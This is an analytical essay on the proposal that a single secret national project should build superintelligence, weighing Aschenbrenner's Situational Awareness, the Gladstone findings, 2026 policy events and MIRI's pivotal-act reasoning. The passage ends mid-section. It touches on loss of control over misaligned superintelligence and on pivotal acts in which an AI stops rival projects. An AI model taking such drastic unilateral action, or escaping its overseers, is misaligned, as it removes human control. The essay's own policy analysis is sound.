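# The case for centralized, secret national control of advanced AI, and the objections to it

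## What is being proposed, and the three claims it combines

Some writers argue that AI far more capable than people can arrive safely only if a single national project builds it, under government command and behind security clearances. The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. In the chapter *The Project*, he expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into one effort, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. Another argument starts from the "pivotal act", an action that would permanently end the danger from unsafe AI projects. It leads to closed research, though not always to government control.

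Private companies still build the leading AI systems. In November 2024, however, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

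### Why some people expect a short and dangerous transition

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as good as skilled people at essentially all cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Superintelligence means a system much more capable than the best people at the same work. The argument is mostly about superintelligence, but AGI matters because it could do the research that produces better AI.

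If AI systems take over that research, progress could become very fast, which the field calls an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner pictures a hundred million AGIs making a decade's advances in a year. Nobody has seen progress that fast, but its early stages can be measured. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR also spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for that estimate, depending on how the benchmarks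 are analysed. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. A doubling is far slower than a decade's advances in a year, but it suggests that AI has started to accelerate its own development.

Speed would matter less if mistakes were cheap. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, is an unsolved problem, and researchers disagree about how hard it is. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that developers may not be able to learn by trial and error here, because nobody could undo the loss of control over a system more powerful than its overseers. (Her paper works out how to make a US government project less dangerous and takes no position on whether to have one.)

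The other worry is theft. A trained AI system consists of its model weights, an enormous set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the system if they have enough chips. Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better systems with the same computing power, are harder to protect because an employee can memorize them.

### Classification, clearances and the "born secret" rule

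Classified information is information that a government restricts by law. The United States grades it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after vetting and can withdraw. Under compartmentalization, even people with a clearance get only the information their own task requires. The most sensitive work happens in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building secured against eavesdropping, where staff leave their phones outside.

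In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US system, Quist traces the compartmentalization of wartime science to a body of civilian scientists under Vannevar Bush. Quist writes that they adopted the practice largely to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. The body's own secretary later judged that it had not needed such rigid divisions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, imposed them on every part of it.

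Under American law, information normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. The one exception is Restricted Data, a category that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created to cover nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power. Information that fits the definition belongs to the category from the moment it originates, so an idea can be "born secret" even if the person who thinks of it neither works for the government nor takes its money. Quist observes that someone without a clearance could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

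The government has applied the law less strictly than it is written. Since 1998, privately generated information has counted as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decides so in writing. This first happened in 2001, for a process that separates isotopes with lasers. The government has taken an unwilling private party to court only once. In 1979, it won a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when others published essentially the same information.

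AI research has no such rule. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take the Atomic Energy Act as the obvious precedent for one, but they expect an AI rule to conflict with the First Amendment, because courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Ordinary classification generally covers only information that the government owns, commissions or controls. Without a new statute, officials who wanted to classify a company's algorithmic secrets would first have to bring the company's work under government control. This is one practical reason why state control and secrecy so often appear together, and it comes from American law rather than from what makes AI safe.

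### Three claims of necessity

The proposal combines three claims: that a safe transition to advanced AI needs a single project, that this project must be under national control, and that it must be secret. Each claim rests on a different premise, so a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

Centralization means reducing the number of frontier AI projects, at the extreme to one. The case for it assumes that danger grows with the number of projects, either because they race each other or because there are more places to steal from, and that no set of rules for several projects could reduce the danger enough. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats the number of projects as a separate question and points out that a government could help secure several companies, not just one. A government can close rival projects at home but usually not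 abroad, so a single American project would still leave a Chinese one.

National control means that a government has the final say over how a project develops and uses AI, whoever owns the project. The proposal assumes that a national government is fit to hold that power and that companies, regulators and international bodies are not. A government could gain control without ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the President might monopolize the computing power needed for large training runs by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. This would end large training runs elsewhere without nationalizing any company, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends. A government could also take a stake in AI companies without controlling them. In June 2026 the Cato Institute described President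 Trump's talk of a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest of them, payable in stock. Such a shareholding would give the public a claim on profits without necessarily giving officials control over any training run.

Centralization and state power are linked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, a government-built project and a public-private partnership as routes to a US national project, and adds that success would probably involve preventing unauthorized development. A company cannot ban its competitors from developing AI, so limiting development to one project requires a government to enforce the limit. This does not imply that the government should also run the laboratory.

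Secrecy means withholding a project's methods, capabilities, risks or decisions from the public. The case for it assumes that openness would help rivals and criminals more than it would help outsiders catch errors. That could easily be true of some of this information and not the rest. For example, fear of theft is a good reason to hide weights and training methods but a poor one to hide bad safety test results.

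All three claims also depend on what "requires" means. A feature such as secrecy helps if it makes a safe transition more likely, and is required if the chance of a safe transition without it is close to zero. Someone who thinks that secrecy would raise the chance from 50 to 60 percent believes that it helps, but must deny that it is required. One credible path to safety without a feature is enough to refute the claim that the feature is required, but doesn't refute the claim that it would help.

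Advocates make both the stronger and the weaker claim. Aschenbrenner claims necessity, writing that security alone is "sufficient to necessitate the government project". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the weaker claim in remarks that Futurism reported in early 2026, saying it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project.

The full thesis is true only if all three claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance and treats them as independent should give the combination about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The claims are probably not independent, since a strong fear of Chinese espionage makes all three seem more likely, but the combination can never be more likely than the least likely of the three.

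### Cases in which the three come apart

Most combinations of the three features have historical examples. The Manhattan Project had all three. The Apollo programme was equally a central government effort and cost about the same share of national income (some 0.4 percent a year), but civilians led it and the public watched. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer it as a model for AGI for that reason. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, concentrates effort in one place under a council of member states and publishes its results. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an AGI project run jointly by governments.

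Secrecy has existed without centralization or national control. In 1940, before the United States was at war, American physicists began to hold back papers on nuclear fission. The government's uranium committee had shown no interest in controls, so scientists and journal editors ran the system themselves. One withheld paper reported that carbon would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured the same property incorrectly and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. This is about as good an example of secrecy working as there is, but it also shows that secrecy can prolong errors, since the German scientists could not read the paper that would have corrected theirs.

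| Case | One project? | National control? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo programme | Yes | Yes | Largely not |
| CERN | Yes | No, several states govern it | No |
| US fission physicists, 1940 | No | No | Yes, for key results |
| Closed private AI laboratory | No | No | Yes, in large part |
| AI companies as open public agencies (Schneier and Sanders) | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

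The table includes the private laboratory because AI can be kept secret without government control, though people sometimes assume otherwise. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to publish its main conclusions, which is more than a classified programme would ordinarily allow.

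The last row comes from Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into public agencies, with research run like a national laboratory, computing run like a water or power utility, and Congress overseeing the research. They want the resulting models to be "open, transparent and responsive", and they reject AGI as a goal. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he appeals to popular sovereignty and calls for using the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation. The government could thus use the same statute for a secret military project or for a public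 seizure sought by the left, and a vote for "nationalization" does not settle which.

These cases show that the features can be separated, but they are weaker evidence about which combination would suit AI, because openness was less risky for Apollo and CERN than it would be for an AI project. A spy who copied the drawings of an Apollo rocket still had to build the rocket, and reading CERN's papers doesn't give anyone a weapon, but a thief who stole the weights of a superintelligence would have most of what matters.

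### The argument in full

The argument below combines the national-security and pivotal-act versions. Premises 5 and 7 are about whether a secret national project could succeed, and the rest are about whether one is necessary. Anyone who recommends such a project has to show both, because it might be necessary and still fail.

1. Superintelligence may arrive within years, through an intelligence explosion that leaves little time to put mistakes right.
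2. A superintelligence that is misaligned, stolen or misused could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
3. Two or more competing projects would race or leak their way into that catastrophe, whatever rules bound them.
4. Only a national government can hold the field to one project, protect it from foreign states and command it responsibly.
5. One country's project can gain a lead over the rest of the world and use it to end the danger from other projects.
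6. The project can keep that lead only if it hides its methods, capabilities, risks and decisions from the public.
7. People inside the project can find and correct its errors, and restrain those who command it, without public criticism.

Therefore a safe transition requires one project, under national control and in secret.

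## The national-security case in Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* begins its case with military power. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The first use of superintelligence would be defence against new threats, such as superhuman hacking, engineered diseases, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy the American nuclear deterrent on the ground. He thinks no government would leave such a technology to a start-up, and compares the idea to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

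Military importance doesn't settle who should build the technology, though, since the Pentagon buys its bombers from private companies, as Aschenbrenner points out. So the case also depends on four things he thinks only a government can supply: protection against spies, a trustworthy chain of command, quick decisions in an emergency, and a way to stop superintelligence from spreading.

### What only a government could supply

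Aschenbrenner expects China's intelligence services to make stealing the model weights their top priority, and thinks a private company probably couldn't stop them. He says adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a secure facility (SCIF) and less freedom to leave the project, with the state helping to guard the data centres. This is his most concrete argument. A company has no intelligence agency and can't investigate its staff as a state can, so AI companies need the government's help. But this doesn't show whether one closed laboratory would be harder to rob than several well-guarded ones.

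Aschenbrenner thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government without the help of the company's employees, because AI would be doing most of their work by then. He notes that AI laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", whereas the courts, the constitution and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have lasted for centuries. The comparison is fair as far as the companies go. But if superintelligence frees a chief executive from needing willing employees, it could also free a president from needing willing generals, and Aschenbrenner doesn't address this possibility.

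Aschenbrenner's argument about speed is aimed at people who would rather regulate the companies. He thinks that in an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week and nobody would fully understand it. He imagines a project whose alignment tests give ambiguous results. Its leaders want to delay the next training run by three months, but then they learn that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. A regulator who spends years writing standards would be no use then. Competing companies may also be unable to slow down together, even if they all want to. This is a good reason to give someone the authority to decide within days, but emergency powers over several companies might also provide that authority.

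Finally, he wants the United States to lead an effort to stop superintelligence from spreading. Both parts of his plan are modeled on nuclear history. Close allies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did under the secret Quebec Agreement during the Second World War. Other countries, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The United States would enforce the bargain if necessary. Only a government can do that, but it can do so without running the laboratory, just as it can limit development at home without running it.

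### What Aschenbrenner concedes

Aschenbrenner's proposal is milder than its reputation. He expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he does not rule out literal nationalization. It could be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud companies. In a footnote he calls this "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He also expects companies to pursue civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed.

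*Situational Awareness* proposes less secrecy than the Manhattan Project had. Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about that project, and the paper says the country probably shouldn't repeat this. Congress would have to provide the money and act as a check, and the paper suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Under the definitions used here, this is national control with some secrecy from the public and much less from Congress.

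Aschenbrenner's most important concession is that he isn't confident a government project could handle the decisions he describes, and he allows that perhaps nobody could. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government's uranium committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and it ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner still supports a government project because he thinks the alternatives are worse, though he accepts that it might well fail.

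### A forecast and a recommendation

The chapter makes both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast, which Aschenbrenner calls his main claim, is that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He says this claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He also recommends the project, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options. The two claims need different evidence, because Washington could start a project that turns out to be a disaster or never start one that would have been a good idea.

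*Situational Awareness* supports its forecast with two precedents, the atomic bomb and the Covid pandemic, in which the American government did very little and then a great deal. Within weeks of official complacency about Covid, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 percent of GDP. These are reasonable precedents for a sudden, expensive intervention, but weaker ones for its form. During the pandemic the government paid several competing companies to develop vaccines and published the results of their trials, so a huge emergency effort was neither centralized nor, for the most part, secret.

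To support its recommendation, *Situational Awareness* has to show that a government project would do better than regulated companies, companies with government security, or an international effort. It discusses regulation in about a paragraph and releasing everything openly in a footnote. It barely considers the middle option, in which the government guards several companies without merging them.

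### From "inevitable" to "start early"

Aschenbrenner argues that if the government project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials will need a couple of years to improve security, learn the subject and build a working merged laboratory. If the government waits until the intelligence explosion to step in, he argues, spies will already have the secrets and the model weights.

An objector can reply that the inevitability of something is no reason to hurry it along. The reply is a little too quick, because sometimes it is a reason. Someone who is certain to need an operation may do well to have it before the illness gets worse. Let E be the value of an early project, L the value of a late one and N the value of having none, and let p be the probability that a project comes anyway if nobody pushes for it. Pushing successfully for an early start is better if

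E > pL + (1 − p)N.

If a government project is certain to happen eventually, Aschenbrenner has to show only that starting early is better than starting late. If it isn't certain, he also has to consider what the world would be like without a project. Suppose someone scores no project at 60, an early one at 40 and a late one at 20. That person should support an early start only if the probability that a project would otherwise happen later is above 0.5. So even an opponent of the project might accept the argument without being certain that one will happen, but the argument does need an estimate of that probability and a serious look at the outcome without a project. Calling the project inevitable lets Aschenbrenner skip both.

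The event p refers to is also defined too broadly. The forecast covers "some form" of government project, and Aschenbrenner's examples range from defence contracts to researchers employed by the military. A broader definition makes the forecast more likely to come true but less useful for deciding whether to merge the laboratories behind security clearances. The argument for starting early depends on the probability of a single merged project, which someone could put at only 20 percent while being 95 percent sure of heavy government involvement.

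Most of the early work he describes doesn't require a merged laboratory either. The government could strengthen the companies' security and brief its own officials now while leaving the companies separate, which would also keep open the decision about whether to merge them. Telling the officials who will make that decision that a project is coming can affect what they decide, because those who believe it will happen anyway have less reason to ask whether it should.

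### The Commission and the Gladstone report

Within five months, the idea had reached an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In November 2024 the Commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as quoted by Gibbons. Aschenbrenner also wants to win the race, but partly so that the project can use some of its lead to work on safety, whereas the Commission's wording mentions only the race. Although the Commission referred to the Manhattan Project, it proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would leave several companies in business.

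Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined the practical problems much more closely. They spent a year on the question at the firm Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data-centre builders and people at the top AI laboratories. They are sympathetic to a national project, which makes the difficulties they report more telling.

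Their findings on security support Aschenbrenner. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws at the company, one that gave access to the weights of its most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. Both went unfixed for months after people reported them. Researchers at several laboratories thought that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Data centres were physically exposed too. A special forces operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion site, and the site's security lead put the repair time at six months to a year. (Simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.)

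Harris and Harris also conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. This conclusion deserves less confidence than the findings about particular flaws, because it rests on the judgement of former officials and on anonymous interviews in a heavily redacted report. They say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

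Other findings count against a secret national project, or at least against the easy version of it:

- **The site.** Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence data centre would use too much energy to hide from foreign adversaries. Spreading it over several states wouldn't help, because the communication links between the sites would be too vulnerable. The project could keep its methods secret, but China would know that it existed and would probably speed up its own work and try sabotage.
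- **The staff.** A senior researcher estimated that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that a large share were Chinese nationals. Strict vetting would cost the project some of its best people. Several security professionals thought the ordinary process for Top Secret clearances too slow, and also not thorough enough.
- **The operator.** Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, didn't think that the government would run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit it to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command, and would leave the building to a partnership with the companies.
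- **The money.** Large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year in discretionary spending. A national project would cost significantly more than that per year.

Situational Awareness leaves the problem of oversight open. It calls for a system like the nuclear chain of command, in which no single person can use the technology unchecked, but admits that nobody has experience designing one for a project like this. It doesn't settle how many people should have to approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, or how to remove a leader whom someone has compromised. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Information about major decisions has to stay within a small group, so control does too, which the paper calls a recipe for the worst kind of corruption. Its partial answers include protection for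 whistleblowers and as much transparency as the project can manage, which it says would also win the United States support abroad.

Harris and Harris don't claim that a national project is required. They list measures the government could take immediately without one, starting with proper security around the existing laboratories, and say these are worth taking either way. Their study, the most detailed on how to build the project, therefore gives some support to acting without one, an option Aschenbrenner hardly considers.

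### How the forecasts have fared

To his credit, Aschenbrenner dated his predictions, so they can be checked. As of December 2026, he has been largely right about the government's interest but not about the form it would take.

Aschenbrenner expected that a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities would shock Washington. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), connects the latest calls for nationalization with Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Thierer also cites reports that Trump's idea of a "partnership" has led to preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

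The government has also used its powers to pressure an AI company. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of the company's model, Claude, in classified military operations, and over whether a private company may limit such use, as economist Russ Roberts and policy analyst Dean Ball discussed on a Hoover Institution podcast (2026). During the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

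In June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a statement that Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, Anthropic said that the only way to comply was to disable both models for all customers. (Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November.) While the order applied, the government had the final say over whether the company could sell its best models, which is a large part of national control. It gained that power through an export rule, without owning the company or merging it with another, and the whole affair was public.

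Defence contracting, the form of national control Aschenbrenner thought most likely, has hardly begun. In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at 92.5 percent at Lockheed Martin and 35.8 percent at Boeing for defence work, compared with 5 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Anthropic. The government isn't yet an important customer of the two AI companies, so its power over them comes from the law.

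The nearest thing to an official project is the Genesis Mission, now a year old. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI into one system, according to the Department of Energy's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated). The department counted 297 projects in the mission's first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. That is less than 1 percent of what the large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

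Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars either. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also had to deny that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Genesis is a public programme that uses AI for science, with rival companies as its suppliers, rather than an attempt to build superintelligence in one secret place.

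Official uses of the term "Super Intelligence" can mislead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains how this differs from the phrase's original meaning. So when the Department of Energy funds "Super Intelligence" for science, it means AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes the force, which Trump announced on 4 October, as a task force for coordinating the federal government's efforts. The announcement didn't mention a laboratory. A hidden project is conceivable, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would run into the energy problem that the Gladstone interviewees agreed on.

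Aschenbrenner's hopes for nonproliferation look furthest from being met. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

| Forecast | When he expected it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Happened early, in November 2024 |
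| The national security state gets heavily involved | 2026–27 | Largely happened, through export rules and procurement law |
| Leading laboratories merge into a national effort | Late 2026–28 | Hasn't happened; the window has just opened |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–28 | Hasn't happened; the window has just opened |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No separate date | Hasn't happened |
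| A coalition of democracies and a nonproliferation regime | No separate date | Little sign of either |
| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028–29 | Not yet due; AI already speeds up AI research |
| Superintelligence exists | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The forecast of a government project has two years left to run, so it is too early to call it wrong. But the events of 2026 weaken the claim that a merged project is the only plausible response, because a frightened government had other tools and used them first.

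### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Much of Aschenbrenner's case depends on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Gibbons, writing in September 2026, finds this comparison everywhere in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. During the Anthropic dispute, the economist Noah Smith used it in the title of a Noahpinion post, *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. The President alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies decide on their own when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

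The nuclear chain of command has avoided disaster so far, but it puts the final decision in one person's hands, which is what Aschenbrenner fears from a chief executive. This is awkward for his argument because he offers that chain of command as the one arrangement that has been proven to work. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to make it.

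The two technologies also do harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon kills when a government launches it, whereas an AI model may do harm later and far from its developer, when some of its many users turn it to malicious ends. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a model to the public, so control over launches is a poor guide to control over releases. Harris and Harris point to another difference, in the range of choices operators have. The operators of a nuclear weapon have roughly two choices, where to aim and whether to fire, so codes and keys can guard them, but people instruct an AI system in ordinary language and can ask for anything.

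AI has also developed in the opposite order from nuclear technology. In Aschenbrenner's account, the government built the bomb before private companies developed nuclear power. Private AI companies already own the models, employ the researchers and sell to the public, and their investors expect a return. General Groves had no such industry to take over. A government that wanted to copy the Manhattan Project today would have to seize or buy out a large, operating commercial industry without slowing it down.

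Superintelligence could still be more dangerous than a bomb, and the historian Adam Tooze distrusts the comparison for roughly that reason. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who look for historical parallels usually choose ones with reassuring endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which everyone survived. We already know that the Manhattan Project worked, that the government kept control of the weapon and that no nuclear war followed, but an AI project would start with no such guarantees.

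### The case against state control

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, opposes both "hard" government control (outright ownership) and "soft" control (shareholdings and profit-sharing). He thinks markets show which ideas work because many companies try different things and some fail. If officials ran or partly owned the AI industry, they would have to pick the companies and technical approaches themselves, which he expects would hurt competition and innovation. He would address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

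Aschenbrenner already accepts most of this. He writes that he believes in the private sector and would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry, but he makes an exception here because he thinks the security stakes are unique. Someone who expects a rival state to steal a superweapon would accept losing some product innovation to prevent it. Thierer's argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that the project would succeed. The project has to stay ahead of China, and it may lose the American lead if it abandons the competition that produced it.

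The economist Tyler Cowen makes that argument directly in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, which The Free Press published on 15 March 2026. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that nationalization would hand the lead to competitors, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. Cowen agrees with Aschenbrenner that there is an arms race and that America's enemies won't slow down, but he draws the opposite conclusion about who should run the American effort. Many of the specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed worked in or with the government and still doubted that it could manage the daily work, which gives Cowen some support. Aschenbrenner's joint venture partly answers the objection because the companies would still do the research, but it would end the competition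 among them.

Cowen's second worry would remain even if the project worked perfectly. In the closing passage he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which might become "the bad guy". Citing the Vietnam War, he argues that the United States isn't always a force for good abroad and might behave worse if nothing could constrain it. He wants capitalism, careful military procurement, and some of the 1960s and 1970s anti-war movement's suspicion of the state.

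Aschenbrenner would reply that someone will hold this power and that an elected government is the least bad candidate. That reply is strong if the only alternatives are a chief executive and the Chinese Communist Party, but weaker if the power could remain divided among several companies, a government that regulates them and a public that can see what both are doing. Whether the power could remain divided depends on how dangerous it is to have several projects at once, and that danger is mostly assumed in the national-security case.

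## Pivotal acts and the case for closed research

According to an argument older than *Situational Awareness*, having several AI projects would be dangerous even without a rival state. Aschenbrenner mostly fears that the wrong country will win, whereas people who reason from pivotal acts fear that one careless team anywhere could kill everyone. They conclude that somebody has to stop all the careless teams permanently, and that a careful project should keep its research to itself until it can do so.

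### What counts as a pivotal act

LessWrong, an online forum where much of the theory of AI alignment first appeared, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their opposites are existential catastrophes, which make a large negative difference over the same span. Researchers once used "pivotal" for both, but by late 2021 they had narrowed it to events that secure a good outcome or make one far more likely.

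The definition comes with a warning against stretching it. Someone who wants a grant to study unemployed truck drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link may be true, but the study would be one small influence among many. LessWrong compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, some red (good) and some black (disastrous). A card that changed the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

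A pivotal act can work without attacking anyone. In one of LessWrong's examples, an AI system copies fifty researchers' minds into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. The copies could do a century of alignment work in under four days. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing anyone. Most of the controversy is about pivotal acts in which a project uses its AI to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

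The warning is useful for discouraging overoptimistic grant applications, but excluding small improvements from the definition doesn't show that they fail to add up. Twenty reforms that each raised the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points would do as much as one act that raised it by forty. Critics have complained that the vocabulary leads people to consider only sudden, drastic moves.

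### From a good future back to a closed project

The case for a closed project appears most fully in an appeal for donations by MIRI (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI started from a good outcome, asked for the likeliest way it could come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now. The chain has eight steps:

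1. In the end, humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. Nobody can yet say much about that future, so anyone who rushed to fix a plan would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Humanity therefore needs a stable period first, with time to develop better judgement and to solve alignment completely.
3. The stable period can begin only after the acute risk from AI has ended, because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will make them badly.
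4. Ending the acute risk takes some technology powerful enough to end it.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
6. Developers should give those systems the fewest capabilities that would suffice, since every extra capability makes alignment harder. MIRI called this "minimal aligned AGI".
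7. Building such a system takes a project with a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety. Its developers must also understand in detail how the system solves problems.
8. That understanding is possible only if leading researchers steer early towards designs that people can understand and align. MIRI thought that most other designs would take years to align afterwards.

The pivotal act comes in the middle of the chain, where the project uses its AI to develop the technology that ends the danger.

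*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. MIRI used "minimal aligned" to mean that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep it as weak as the task allows. Some readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending minimal safety work.

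MIRI was looking for the most likely route, so the chain can't show that the route is required. In a footnote, MIRI added that other paths were likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources. The chain also includes almost nothing about who should run the project. None of its eight steps mentions a government, and MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a small start-up and a large multinational collaboration.

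### Six conditions for an adequate project

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky 2022) lists what the project at step 7 would need. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI released it four and a half years later, after its staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with.

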